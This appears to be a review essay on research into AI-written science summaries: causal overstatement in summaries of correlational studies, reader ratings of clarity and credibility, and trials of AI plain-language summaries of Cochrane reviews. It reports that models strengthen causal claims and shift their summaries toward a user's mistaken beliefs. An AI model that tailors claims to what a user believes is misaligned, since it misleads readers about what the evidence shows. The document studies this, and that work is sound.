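Peters and Chin-Yee count the second and fourth sentences as generalised but would not count the third, even though the survey cannot support it. Their examples from real summaries include both broader associations and new causal claims. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with less cancer, which is a broader claim but not a more causal one. Another abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated" with a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk", which turns an association into an effect. The study's totals combine the two kinds of change, so they can't show how often models strengthened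 causal claims.

Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the abstract, so they counted any broader wording as an overgeneralisation. But broader wording can be correct. If a large, well-run trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure, "the drug lowers blood pressure" is broader than the abstract's past tense and may be exactly what the trial was meant to establish. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such claims can be justified and useful, and they did not check whether the evidence supported each one. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get a claim of the same scope as the original.

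Their own figures partly support the objection. Generalised conclusions appeared in 108 of the 200 abstracts, including 88 of the 100 from science journals but only 20 of the 100 from medical journals. Leading medical journals commonly report results in the past tense, so a model that summarises their papers in the present tense is partly following the style of *Nature* or *Science*.

The objection is weaker when the narrower wording gives readers information they need. One abstract reported that two particular doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes. This wording leaves out the doses and the time limit, and adds a safety claim that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

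### Correlational studies become causal summaries

Overstatement is easier to identify in summaries of cross-sectional studies, because that design alone cannot support a causal claim, however the abstract is worded.

The first tests of this kind used headlines. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024) asked three models for catchy headlines for 100 abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and US patents. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) ran a larger test with 1,000 abstracts. GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines in 35.4% of cases, Gemini-1.5-Pro in 28.9% and Claude-3.5-Sonnet in 17.5%. The paper compared these rates with 22% for human press releases in an earlier study.

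These results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced all three models. The comparison with people was also loose, because asking for a catchy headline about UFOs and patents encourages joke answers, and the count included headlines hedged with "may" or "might".

Isch and colleagues used real research. They had prepared four versions of 28 abstracts from top journals for an experiment with human readers, and they gave the same versions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Silicon Canals reports how often its summaries made causal claims:

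| What GPT-4.1 received | Causal summaries |
|---|---|
| The original abstract, with causal wording | 99.3% |
| The abstract rewritten in associational wording | 89.8% |
| The original plus a note that the study was cross-sectional and could not by itself establish causality | 41.7% |
| The original plus the note and feedback, labelled as coming from AI, on problems of interpretation | 30.3% |

When abstracts used causal wording, GPT-4.1 unsurprisingly kept it in 99.3% of summaries. These summaries overstated the evidence but did not necessarily make stronger claims than the abstracts did. More worryingly, GPT-4.1 added a causal claim to 89.8% of summaries of abstracts that had been rewritten to make none. Correcting the verbs in an abstract therefore did little to keep causal claims out of its summary.

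A note about the study's design worked much better, even though the abstract beside it still used causal wording. The experiment did not combine the note with the associational rewrite, which might have worked better still. All 28 original abstracts used causal wording, so these percentages are not estimates for research in general. Software classified the summaries, and any errors it made would affect the exact figures.

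A follow-up used more models and prompts closer to what people write when they want a lay summary. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 100 articles each, using four prompts. Every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did when the prompt asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, and also when it asked for the findings' real-world significance. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, model summaries removed hedges and introduced causal claims where articles had described only associations.

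This result links simple style to causal strength more directly than the readability studies do, but it does not show that short words themselves make causal claims stronger. A model might leave out qualifications because it interprets a request for simple language as allowing this, or because it learned from popular science writing that usually leaves them out.

Isch and colleagues found no evidence that AI summaries of full papers stated causal claims more or less strongly than summaries of abstracts, for any model or prompt. The extra causal claims in many full papers may cancel out the benefit of a longer discussion of limitations. A model may also leave the limitations out of a short summary.

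### Asking for caution

A prompt that explicitly asked for caution reduced causal language in every model except GPT-4.1, and the average across the five was 5.0%. However, one of the paper's figure captions describes a reduction in all five models. According to *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, from the team's own Annenberg School for Communication, some prompts produced summaries with fewer causal overstatements than the papers' abstracts.

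Peters and Chin-Yee found instead that asking for accuracy made matters worse, but they tested different models and counted generics rather than causal claims. "Eating breakfast daily is linked to lower stress" is a generic but not a causal claim, so only their count would include it. They also asked models to avoid inaccuracies, which leaves the model to decide what an inaccuracy is, whereas a request for caution indicates how the wording should change.

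Suppose the abstract of the breakfast survey ends as many do: "Habitual breakfast consumption was inversely associated with perceived stress. Promoting breakfast may be a useful strategy for stress reduction." The second sentence implies an effect that the survey did not establish. In an invented but typical example, a model asked for eighth-grade language writes, "Eating breakfast every day can help lower your stress." This summary omits the survey and merges the association with the implied effect. If asked to explain why the finding matters, the model might write, "A simple breakfast could be the key to a calmer day", which is hedged but still implies that breakfast reduces stress.

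If the prompt also explains that the researchers surveyed people only once, and asks the model not to suggest that breakfast caused the difference, a good response would be: "Adults who ate breakfast every day felt less stress. The survey asked them only once, so it cannot show that breakfast was the reason." This is 24 words instead of nine, but it scores at about grade 5 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, well below the eighth-grade target. But Isch and colleagues put the requests for plain language and for caution in separate prompts, so their results don't show how reliably a model can follow both at once.

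The user's beliefs can also affect the summary. When Carro, Mester and colleagues changed their prompt so that the user wrongly described the finding as causal, all three models wrote causal headlines more often, GPT-4o-Mini most of all. The University of Pennsylvania team reports that models can describe the same paper differently depending on the user's attitudes and beliefs. Someone who asks a chatbot how breakfast reduces stress may therefore get a stronger claim than someone who asks what the survey found.

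Peters and Chin-Yee also propose lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but ordinary chatbot users often can't change this setting. Another proposal is for developers to add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. That would stop a summary from changing "lowered" to "lowers", but not from changing "was associated with lower" to "lowered".

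It is not clear whether newer models do better. Most of the newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested generalised more than the older ones, with ChatGPT-4.5 as the main exception. They recommended Claude because its summaries stayed closest to the originals, but in Isch and colleagues' later test, plain-language prompts led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make more unhedged causal claims too. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the most recent models in that test, and their developers have since released others. Neither team compared AI-written lay summaries of cross-sectional studies with human-written lay summaries of the same studies. That comparison would show more directly whether replacing a human writer with a model makes causal overstatement more common.

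## How readers rate clarity and credibility when the author is hidden

A causal overstatement does more damage if readers trust the text that contains it. The best-known evidence on whether readers trust AI-written summaries comes from two experiments by Markowitz (2024), which compared GPT-4's summaries of PNAS papers with the authors' own. Participants, who did not know who had written each text, found GPT-4's summaries much clearer in both experiments. In the first, they also rated the scientist behind GPT-4's summaries as slightly more credible, but most of this advantage disappeared in the second, which used more summaries.

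### Two experiments with PNAS summaries

In Study 2, the first experiment, Markowitz recruited 274 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The experiment used the five pairs of summaries that differed most in their use of common words. For each of three of the five papers, participants read either GPT-4's summary or the authors', chosen at random. Study 3 used the same procedure with 250 new participants, but with 20 pairs. Each participant read five summaries and took a comprehension test after each one.

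On seven-point scales, participants in Study 2 rated GPT-4's summaries 1.47 points higher for clarity and 1.48 points higher for how much they understood. In Study 3, these differences were 1.09 and 0.96 points. Participants' ratings of the author differed much less.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Study 2: GPT-4 | Study 2: PNAS authors | Gap | Study 3: GPT-4 | Study 3: PNAS authors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
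| Scientist is credible | 4.72 | 4.47 | +0.25 | 4.81 | 4.73 | +0.08 |
| Scientist is trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.42 | +0.28 | 4.71 | 4.64 | +0.07 |
| Scientist is intelligent | 5.00 | 5.15 | −0.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 | −0.17 |
| Average of these three | 4.81 | 4.68 | +0.13 | 4.86 | 4.87 | −0.01 |

The credibility and trust gaps in Study 2 were statistically reliable but small. Which version people read accounted for about 21% of the variation in clarity ratings but only 1% in credibility ratings. In Study 3, neither gap was significant (p = 0.099 for credibility and p = 0.146 for trust). Intelligence was the only judgement of the scientist that differed reliably in both experiments, and it favoured the PNAS authors. In Study 3, lower intelligence ratings for the AI summaries offset their small gains in credibility and trust, so the average of the three ratings was nearly the same for both versions.

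The intelligence result suggests that easy prose does not improve every impression of its author. It contradicts earlier research, cited by Markowitz, in which people judged authors who used simple words to be more intelligent. Markowitz concludes that readers can think a scientist is intelligent without finding them credible or trustworthy.

Publicity about the research claimed more about trust than the two experiments together support. Michigan State University, where Markowitz works, announced that AI-generated summaries "may help restore trust in scientists". *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists* (Dolan, 2025) reports that credibility and trust ratings did not differ significantly in Study 3, but its headline gives only the more favourable result. Participants also rated an unnamed scientist immediately after reading a short text, so their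 ratings are weak evidence that such summaries could restore public trust.

### Why the credibility gap shrank

Markowitz offers several explanations for the weaker results in Study 3. The 20 pairs covered more subjects than the five did, and simple writing may help a scientist's image more in some fields than in others. The five pairs also had the largest differences in common words, so adding the next 15 weakened the contrast. As a result, the true effect may have been smaller than the sample size was chosen to detect.

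The clarity ratings only partly support the idea of a weaker contrast. From Study 2 to Study 3, the clarity gap fell by about a quarter, while the credibility gap fell by two thirds and the trust gap by three quarters. If the credibility gap had shrunk by the same proportion as the clarity gap, it would have been about 0.19 in Study 3. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.18, which just excludes that value. This check is rough because Study 2's estimate is also uncertain, but it suggests that something besides the weaker contrast helped reduce the credibility gap.

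The five pairs in Study 2 may have been unusual. In the statistical models, Markowitz allowed some summaries to get higher ratings than others overall, but assumed that GPT-4's advantage was the same for every paper. With so few papers, one or two especially good GPT-4 summaries could have produced much of the effect.

The comprehension test may also have changed how people read. Markowitz says readers prefer simple writing when they have no particular goal, but participants in Study 3 knew that questions were coming. People reading for content may rely less on how easy a text feels when they judge its author. Markowitz did not test this, but it matters in practice because someone looking up a health question also has a goal.

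### What readers understood

Readers of GPT-4's summaries scored higher on Markowitz's comprehension index than readers of the authors' summaries (0.19 against −0.22, p < 0.001). The index adds together standardised scores from a multiple-choice question and a written answer, and almost all the evidence for the gain comes from the written answers. Participants summarised the study in their own words on a new page, where they could no longer see the text. Their answers scored an average of 0.92 for accuracy after GPT-4's version and 0.72 after the authors' version.

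The multiple-choice results did not differ reliably (p = 0.112), although Dolan wrote that readers of the AI summaries were more likely to answer correctly. The paper's averages, 0.61 and 0.40, appear to be log-odds, the scale this kind of statistical model uses. If so, they correspond to about 65% and 60% correct. A gain of five percentage points would be useful, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from no gain.

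A much larger experiment did detect an improvement of about this size. For *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions simplified by a language model with the aim of losing as little information as possible. The 31 texts covered biomedical research, biology, law, finance, literature, philosophy, aerospace and computer science. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions and rated the texts 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale.

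This makes it more plausible that Markowitz's multiple-choice difference was real. However, the Google researchers compared simplified text with the original, so their result doesn't show that a model explains research better than a person who is also trying to write simply. In medicine, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (2025) reports that readers understood human-written summaries better, even though they rated the human-written and LLM-generated ones similarly.

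The written answers in Study 3 are harder to interpret because two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4, graded them. The models were not told which version each participant had read, and their grades agreed fairly well (a weighted kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But two related models can share a bias. GPT-4 had also written the AI summaries, so if participants repeated some of its phrasing, the models may have rated those answers as clearer or more accurate than a person would have.

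Markowitz also ran the answers through LIWC, the word-counting program from the text comparison. Participants who had read GPT-4's version used more adjectives and more concrete language, which Markowitz takes as signs of a more detailed answer. They could also have picked up these words from the summary.

None of these measures shows whether readers understood what kind of evidence a study provides. Suppose GPT-4 had summarised the breakfast survey as "eating breakfast every day lowers stress", and a participant wrote, "They found that a daily breakfast makes people less stressed." A grader comparing this answer with the summary would mark it as accurate, even though it misstates what the survey found. The multiple-choice questions have a similar limitation. Each had to be answerable from both versions, so none could depend on a detail of the study's design that only one version mentioned.

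### Whether simple wording explains the ratings

Markowitz attributes the differences in ratings to simplicity. Random assignment shows that something about GPT-4's versions caused the differences, but not that it was the simple wording, because the two versions of each summary were separate texts that could differ in other ways.

The GPT-4 and human-written summaries could differ in content, because GPT-4 worked from the abstract alone while the authors knew the whole paper. They might have emphasised different findings or given different amounts of background. In the text comparison, Markowitz had checked that differences in topic did not explain GPT-4's simpler language. That check covers the language of the 800 pairs, but it does not show why participants preferred one text to another.

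The GPT-4 and human-written summaries could also differ in causal strength, which Markowitz did not measure. If GPT-4 described some associations as effects, readers may have responded to the more definite claims rather than the plainer words. But the experiments don't show that GPT-4's summaries made stronger claims, so they aren't evidence that readers trust causal overstatement.

The choice of pairs probably exaggerated the effects. Markowitz selected five pairs and then 20 from a pool of 800, the most extreme 0.6% and 2.5%. The authors' statements in these pairs were probably more technical than usual. Selecting extreme cases is a sensible way to test whether simplicity can have any effect, but the results overestimate what would happen if a journal replaced all its authors' statements with GPT-4's. Consistent with this, the effects were smaller in Study 3, which used the less extreme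 set, than in Study 2.

Most participants read a mixture of summaries by GPT-4 and by the authors. Reading a dense text just after a simple one may make the dense one seem worse and the simple one seem better. Someone who reads a single summary on a journal's website has nothing to compare it with.

Even a large credibility gap would not have shown whether readers believed the findings, because participants rated the scientist and the instructions directed their attention to the writing.

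### Readers took the simpler text for human work

Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that a human had written each summary and, separately, that AI had. They tended to attribute the AI summaries to humans and the human summaries to AI.

| Average agreement (1 to 7) | Study 2: GPT-4 | Study 2: PNAS authors | Study 3: GPT-4 | Study 3: PNAS authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Written by a human" | 4.80 | 4.29 | 4.58 | 4.27 |
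| "Written by Artificial Intelligence" | 3.68 | 4.10 | 3.90 | 4.08 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so participants were close to undecided about whether a human or an AI wrote the authors' summaries, and leaned towards thinking a human wrote GPT-4's. They seem to have associated complicated prose with machines.

Czech readers also began with wrong expectations about how rigid in style and how easy to read AI texts would be. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 native Czech speakers read pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and said which was easier to read and which a human had written. The passages came from many genres, and the researchers had asked GPT-4o to continue a human text in the same style, not to simplify it. One group found out after each pair whether they had been right,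 and this group became more accurate and corrected its assumptions about readability. The mistake that Markowitz found may therefore become less common as people see more AI writing and learn who wrote it.

Participants' guesses about who wrote each summary may have affected their credibility ratings. Markowitz hid the true author, but participants could infer from the questions about AI that a machine might have written the text. The questions came in random order, so some participants saw the ones about AI before they rated the scientist, and everyone had seen them by the second summary. If people give more credit to authors they believe are human, GPT-4's summaries may have seemed more credible when participants thought a person wrote them. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that readers with machine-learning expertise could not reliably identify AI-written abstracts either, but that their guesses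 influenced their ratings.

### Later experiments with other texts and readers

Before Markowitz's experiments, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) found in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* that people rated human-written and AI-generated texts as similarly credible. Several research teams have since compared reactions to AI-written and other research texts, but they used different materials and questions, so their results extend Markowitz's without directly replicating them.

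*Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of a study that found no advantage for AI. The team worked with the International Food Policy Research Institute, whose researchers had already published blog posts about their own papers. ChatGPT-4 wrote new posts of about the same length on the same papers. Each of 366 people in 11 countries in Africa and Asia then read one post and rated it from 0 to 4 on ten qualities, such as a clear rationale, an appropriate tone and ease of understanding.

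Every participant was told who had written the post, sometimes falsely. The closest comparison to a hidden author is therefore between people who read an AI-written post and people who read a human-written one, when both groups believed the author was human. The AI-written posts scored 5% to 6% lower on overall quality. This difference met only a loose standard of significance (p < 0.1), so it is weak evidence that the AI posts were worse. Markowitz's results would predict higher scores for the AI posts, but this comparison shows no sign of that.

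ChatGPT-4's posts scored as easier to read on readability formulas, with an average reading level of grade 14.6, compared with 16.9 for the human-written posts. Their sentences averaged 20 words instead of 27. But readers who believed a human had written the AI posts rated them lower for ease of understanding. These readers also rated their visual presentation lower, although the researchers had made the layout identical, so a general impression of the post may have influenced the individual scores.

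Keenan and colleagues suspect that the makeup of their audience explains the result. Over 80% of participants had at least a master's degree, and many were specialists in the subject. On average they wanted a post of nearly eight pages with six or seven figures, much longer than the ones they read. Such readers may want the detail that a simpler text leaves out. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment included no comparable group of general readers, and a post's reading level did not reliably change how people rated its overall quality.

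Readers with a scientific background sometimes prefer simpler text. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, readers from other scientific and technical fields preferred a model's simplified version for simplicity in 70 of 92 judgements, and about as often for understanding. They favoured it less for how natural it sounded, seeing no difference in 42 judgements and preferring the original in 14. These readers were judging text outside their own field, whereas many of the food-policy readers were judging text within theirs. This difference may matter more than their level of education.

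*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) comes closer to testing whether readability produces confidence. Participants acting as authors edited abstracts written by either a person or an AI, and in some conditions they did not know which. They were more confident in their edited version when the original was AI-written. They also found the AI-written originals more readable, and most of the direct effect of AI authorship on confidence disappeared once the researchers accounted for readability. Reviewers, however, were about equally likely to accept the edited abstracts whether a person or an AI had written the original (p = 0.346).

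That pattern fits the theory that people mistake ease of reading for quality, but does not prove it. Perceived readability was not randomly assigned, so participants who already felt confident may have rated the text as more readable. Participants also rated their confidence in their own editing, not in the science.

The largest credibility gains come from an experiment with much more artificial texts. For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote short passages about artificial sweeteners and weight that gave the same facts with different degrees of certainty. They then put each passage through a chain of 100 rewrites by Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, which at each step had to share the important parts with the next AI. A final step prepared the text for a human reader. About 200 people each read one hedged and one assertive passage, either both original or both rewritten.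 Unlike Markowitz, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked readers about the text rather than its author.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Hedged: original | Hedged: rewritten | Assertive: original | Assertive: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trust | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

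The credibility gains of 0.64 and 0.90 are several times larger than the 0.25 in Markowitz's Study 2, but they came from rewriting passages that were deliberately strange. Across the full set, the original wording ranged from calling the benefit speculative to calling it a mathematical fact, and few scientists would write either way. Almost any rewrite towards ordinary prose could have made the passages more believable.

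The model made hedged passages more assertive and assertive passages more cautious, until nearly all expressed moderate confidence. Readers found both kinds more credible after the rewrite. AI rewriting can therefore make a text more believable while weakening its claims, so a higher credibility rating does not by itself show that the model has overstated something. The more convincing text also did not make people more willing to use sweeteners.

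One text can also gain credibility while a similar process removes information from another. Ghafouri and Ferrara put a 195-word news article about library renovations through the same chain, which cut it to about 50 words. People who read the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the final version, because many of the answers were no longer in it. These readers noticed that the short version told them less. Readers may find it harder to notice when a summary of a survey leaves out how the researchers collected their data, since those who have never seen the paper have no reason to expect that information.

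## Reader trials with summaries of medical research

The most formal comparisons of AI-written and human summaries come from medicine, and most of them use Cochrane's reviews of treatments. Markowitz asked readers to judge the scientist behind a summary, whereas the medical studies assess what readers learned from the text, whether they trust it and whether it is good enough to publish. Two of them are non-inferiority trials, in which researchers try to show that a new method is not much worse than the one it might replace.

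### What "non-inferior" means

If an ordinary experiment shows no difference between two kinds of summary, they may be equally good, or the experiment may have been too small to tell them apart. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers choose a margin before they collect any data, which is the largest loss they would accept in return for the new method's advantages, such as saved time. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. If the loss at the worst end of that range is smaller than the margin, they call the new method non-inferior.

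Suppose a trial compares how well people understand an AI-written and a human-written summary of the same study, with a margin of 10 percentage points. Here are three invented results.

| AI score minus human score (95% confidence interval) | Non-inferior? | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to +5 points | Yes | No |
| −8 to −2 points | Yes | Yes, the AI summary is worse |
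| −14 to +8 points | Not shown | No |

In the second row, readers understood the AI summary less well, but it passes because the loss is within the margin. In the third row, the difference isn't significant, but the AI summary fails because the true loss could be as large as 14 points.

The finding also applies only to the outcome the researchers measured. If none of the questions tested whether readers mistook a correlation for a causal effect, AI summaries could be no worse for comprehension overall and still lead more readers to make that mistake.

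### ChatGPT-4o against published Cochrane summaries

In *ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o the abstracts of 18 recent reviews, one at a time, with a long prompt based on Cochrane's own guidance. They used its first answer each time, unedited. Four people then rated each AI-written summary and each published one without knowing which was which. Two were laypeople from a group of 11 the researchers found through personal networks and social media. The other two belonged to a Cochrane editorial group and were also authors of the paper.

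All raters scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on three qualities, with a margin of 1 point. The two professionals also checked each summary against ten criteria from Cochrane's guidance.

| Measure | ChatGPT-4o | Published summaries |
|---|---|---|
| How well it informed the rater (median) | 9 | 8 |
| How easy it was to read (median) | 10 | 8 |
| How suitable the level of detail was (median) | 9 | 8 |
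| Good enough to submit with the review | 64% of ratings | 36% of ratings |
| Describes the limitations of the evidence well enough (professionals only) | 64% of ratings | 36% of ratings |

ChatGPT-4o scored significantly higher on all three qualities, so the margin hardly mattered. Raters judged each summary separately and could have accepted or rejected both versions, so the 64% and 36% for submission did not have to add up to 100%.

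Only the trial's criterion on limitations dealt with the quality of the evidence. ChatGPT-4o did better on it than the human authors, but the professionals still found its account of the limitations inadequate in about a third of their ratings. None of the ten criteria specifically covered whether the strength of a causal verb matched the certainty of the evidence. A summary could mention that the trials were small and still use "reduces" where Cochrane's rules call for "may reduce".

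The comparison also favoured ChatGPT-4o because the researchers based both its prompt and the checklist on the same guidance. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues acknowledge that the human authors may not have followed this guidance, and recommend that a future trial give human writers the same instructions. The prompt took several attempts, because earlier versions led ChatGPT to invent, omit or change content. The results therefore don't show how well it would respond to a casual request.

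Raters said how well informed they felt, but nobody tested their understanding. The two can differ. The 150 US laypeople in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* rated AI-written and human-written summaries similarly but understood the human-written ones better. GPT-4 wrote six versions of each of 50 biomedical summaries, following different instructions, and the researchers did not edit them. The version written specifically to be simple was rated the least simple.

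Readers answered three multiple-choice questions per summary, on the study's motivation, methods and main results, but none on how certain the results were. Their answers may also be unreliable. The main comparison used all 1,346 complete responses, but only 459 of them passed a stricter quality check, which removed people who failed an attention question or were unusually fast or slow.

AI simplification does much better when it is compared with the original paper. In the Google experiment, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, it raised comprehension scores by 14.6 percentage points for biomedical papers and by 3.9 points across all subject areas. Participants had no education in the subject they read about. Simplification also made them more confident in their answers, and this effect was reliable in more subject areas than the improvement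 in scores. Easier text may therefore sometimes increase readers' confidence without improving their understanding.

### When people correct the AI's draft

The University of Galway's trial, HIET-1, tested AI-assisted summaries, which a model drafts and people revise. Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*. In the protocol, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2025) planned for two experts to check each draft against a list, with up to three rounds of changes. An expert would then finalise the text, and a member of the public would review its clarity. The team found and corrected numerical errors in ChatGPT's drafts before the trial began.

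In September 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 465 adults to read either three AI-assisted summaries or the three published Cochrane summaries of the same reviews, and included 453 in the main analysis. Most were probably lay readers. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), excludes anyone with training or work experience in health, but the later protocol lists no such exclusion.

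The trial had five outcomes, each with its own margin.

| Outcome | Judged by | Margin | AI-assisted | Human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Ten questions per summary | 10 percentage points | 88.9% | 89.0% | Non-inferior |
| Readability (Flesch-Kincaid grade) | Software | 1 grade | 8.20 | 8.38 | Non-inferiority not shown |
| Quality of information | Experts | 10 percentage points | 100% | 100% | All summaries met the standard |
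| Safety | Experts | 10 percentage points | 100% | 100% | All summaries met the standard |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Readers | 0.5 points | 3.98 | 3.91 | Non-inferior |

The comprehension result is strong. The confidence interval for the difference, −1.9 to 2.0 percentage points, is well within the margin. Devane and colleagues mistakenly compare the margin with the upper end of the interval, which is the best case for AI, instead of the lower end. This doesn't change the conclusion, because the lower end is also well within the margin.

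The readability result is a real example of the third row in the invented table. The AI-assisted summaries had a slightly easier average grade level, but with only three texts per group, the interval also included a difference of 1.72 grades in the harder direction. The perfect scores for quality and safety also come from three summaries per group. Even if the process produced acceptable summaries only 60% of the time, all three would pass about 22% of the time.

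Readers responded to five statements about trustworthiness, including "I trust the information provided in this summary" and one about using the summary to make health decisions. These statements measure the credibility of a claim more directly than Markowitz's questions about an unnamed scientist. Readers trusted the AI-assisted and human-written summaries about equally and could not tell them apart. They attributed the summary to AI with human review in 56% of cases when it was AI-assisted and 55% when it was human-written.

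HIET-1 also did more than the other trials to test whether readers understood the quality of the evidence. Of the ten questions planned for each summary, one was about the main limitations and another about the strength or certainty of the evidence. However, a total score can hide lower accuracy on these two questions. If readers did equally well on the other eight, accuracy on these two could fall by 50 percentage points before the total fell by 10. The actual interval is much narrower, but its lower end would still allow a fall of nearly 10 points on the two questions. Readers could also know how certain the evidence is without knowing whether it supports a causal claim.

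The experts, who compared each summary with the full review, were also meant to check whether it presented limitations and uncertainties appropriately. Because of this human checking, the trial supports using ChatGPT as a drafting tool but can't show how readers would respond to ChatGPT's unedited text. According to Cochrane's *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI*, tens of thousands of people reach its plain language summaries through AI-assisted platforms, and many never open the original, so they may be reading a paraphrase that no expert has checked.

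### Summaries tailored to individual readers

A chatbot can also answer a reader's questions and adapt the text to them, which a published summary can't do. *ReLay* tested this with 50 people in the US who had no medical training. Each first read three Cochrane summaries written by experts. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract, then read a summary the model wrote in response to their conversation. Nobody edited these summaries.

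Participants scored an average of 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension questions after the tailored summaries and 9.03 after the expert ones. The difference of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39) is about 7% of the maximum score. Participants also rated the tailored summaries higher on all nine qualities, especially on how well they explained unfamiliar ideas. But people who gave higher ratings did not score higher on the comprehension questions, so the ratings are a poor guide to what people had learned.

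Tailoring may not explain the whole gain. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could have helped with the later ones. The tailored summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398 for the expert summaries, and participants had already discussed the abstract with the chatbot. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, 50 finished the experiment, and those who stayed may have been more interested in the task or more comfortable with it.

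Scores fell for 13 participants, mostly by a single point. The researchers read the conversations of the five whose scores fell further. One of them had asked about programmes to improve children's diet and physical activity in childcare, which the review had found to have little or no effect. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, and the participant then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions. The researchers think that plausible background like this encouraged people to assume a benefit. This is only one case, and the cause is uncertain, but it shows how a reader could come to believe in an effect that the chatbot never claimed.

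In a separate test without readers, five models wrote summaries with and without information about the intended reader. GPT-5.2's scores, which range from 0 to 1, show both benefits and drawbacks of tailoring.

| Score for GPT-5.2's summaries | Not tailored | Tailored using survey answers | Tailored using a short life story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the reader's questions | 0.425 | 0.564 | 0.557 |
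| Restated findings match the abstract | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.923 |
| Added explanations have support in other research | 0.642 | 0.509 | 0.488 |

Tailored summaries answered more of the readers' questions but also added more unsupported explanations. Some of these may have been true, because the software checked each against only five passages from the research literature. GPT-5.2 was also the judge, although it agreed with the majority of human experts on 91% of 77 sampled claims.

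The researchers also looked for summaries that reinforced bias about protected groups. They found none from GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, but when Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, received the reader's life story, 6.5% of its summaries reinforced such bias. That figure is less reliable, because the automated judge agreed with the majority of human raters on only 60% of the summaries they checked.

These trials did not directly test causal certainty. The medical annotators chose comprehension questions about each review's motivation and results and left out details of its methods. A question such as "Did the programme improve children's diets?" tests whether readers know what the review found, but not whether they know why a randomised trial can answer that question and a survey usually can't.

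### Why a Cochrane review is an easier case

Cochrane reviews often pool randomised trials, so a causal verb is often appropriate. Their authors also grade the certainty of the evidence, and Cochrane's template gives a wording for each grade. A model summarising such a review can often keep both the verb and the hedge used in the review.

Suppose a Cochrane review of randomised trials finds, with moderate certainty, that people assigned to eat breakfast were less stressed. The correct summary is "Eating breakfast probably reduces stress." A model that drops "probably" overstates the certainty, but the trials do support an effect. For the breakfast survey, even "probably reduces" would be wrong. The model would have to identify the study as correlational and make a different kind of claim, such as "people who ate breakfast felt less stressed". Even a carefully worded abstract might not be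 enough to make it do so, as Isch and colleagues found with GPT-4.1.

A good result with Cochrane reviews is therefore weak evidence that a model would handle a survey well. Cochrane authors have already done much of the work of deciding what the evidence supports, although their reviews can still be difficult because some include non-randomised studies and others find only weak evidence or no clear effect.

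In *Plain Language Summarization of Environmental Health Research Using Generative AI*, Wade, Anderson and colleagues (2026) describe workshops they held in Louisville, Kentucky, with 97 people from community groups, most of them high school students in a mentoring programme. Participants discussed GPT-4o's summaries of three observational papers, which reported associations between exposure to volatile organic compounds (chemicals that evaporate easily into the air) and problems with blood vessels, blood pressure and the liver. The researchers had checked the summaries for accuracy but do not describe editing them.

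Participants wanted summaries of 300 to 400 words at a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, with headings and with definitions before the findings. They found a 600-word narrative too dense and a 300-word bulleted list easy to read but missing too much context. They also wanted to know why the research mattered to their communities, and adults asked for more about the unequal burden of pollution. The workshops collected opinions but did not measure comprehension, trust, or whether readers thought the chemicals had caused the health problems.

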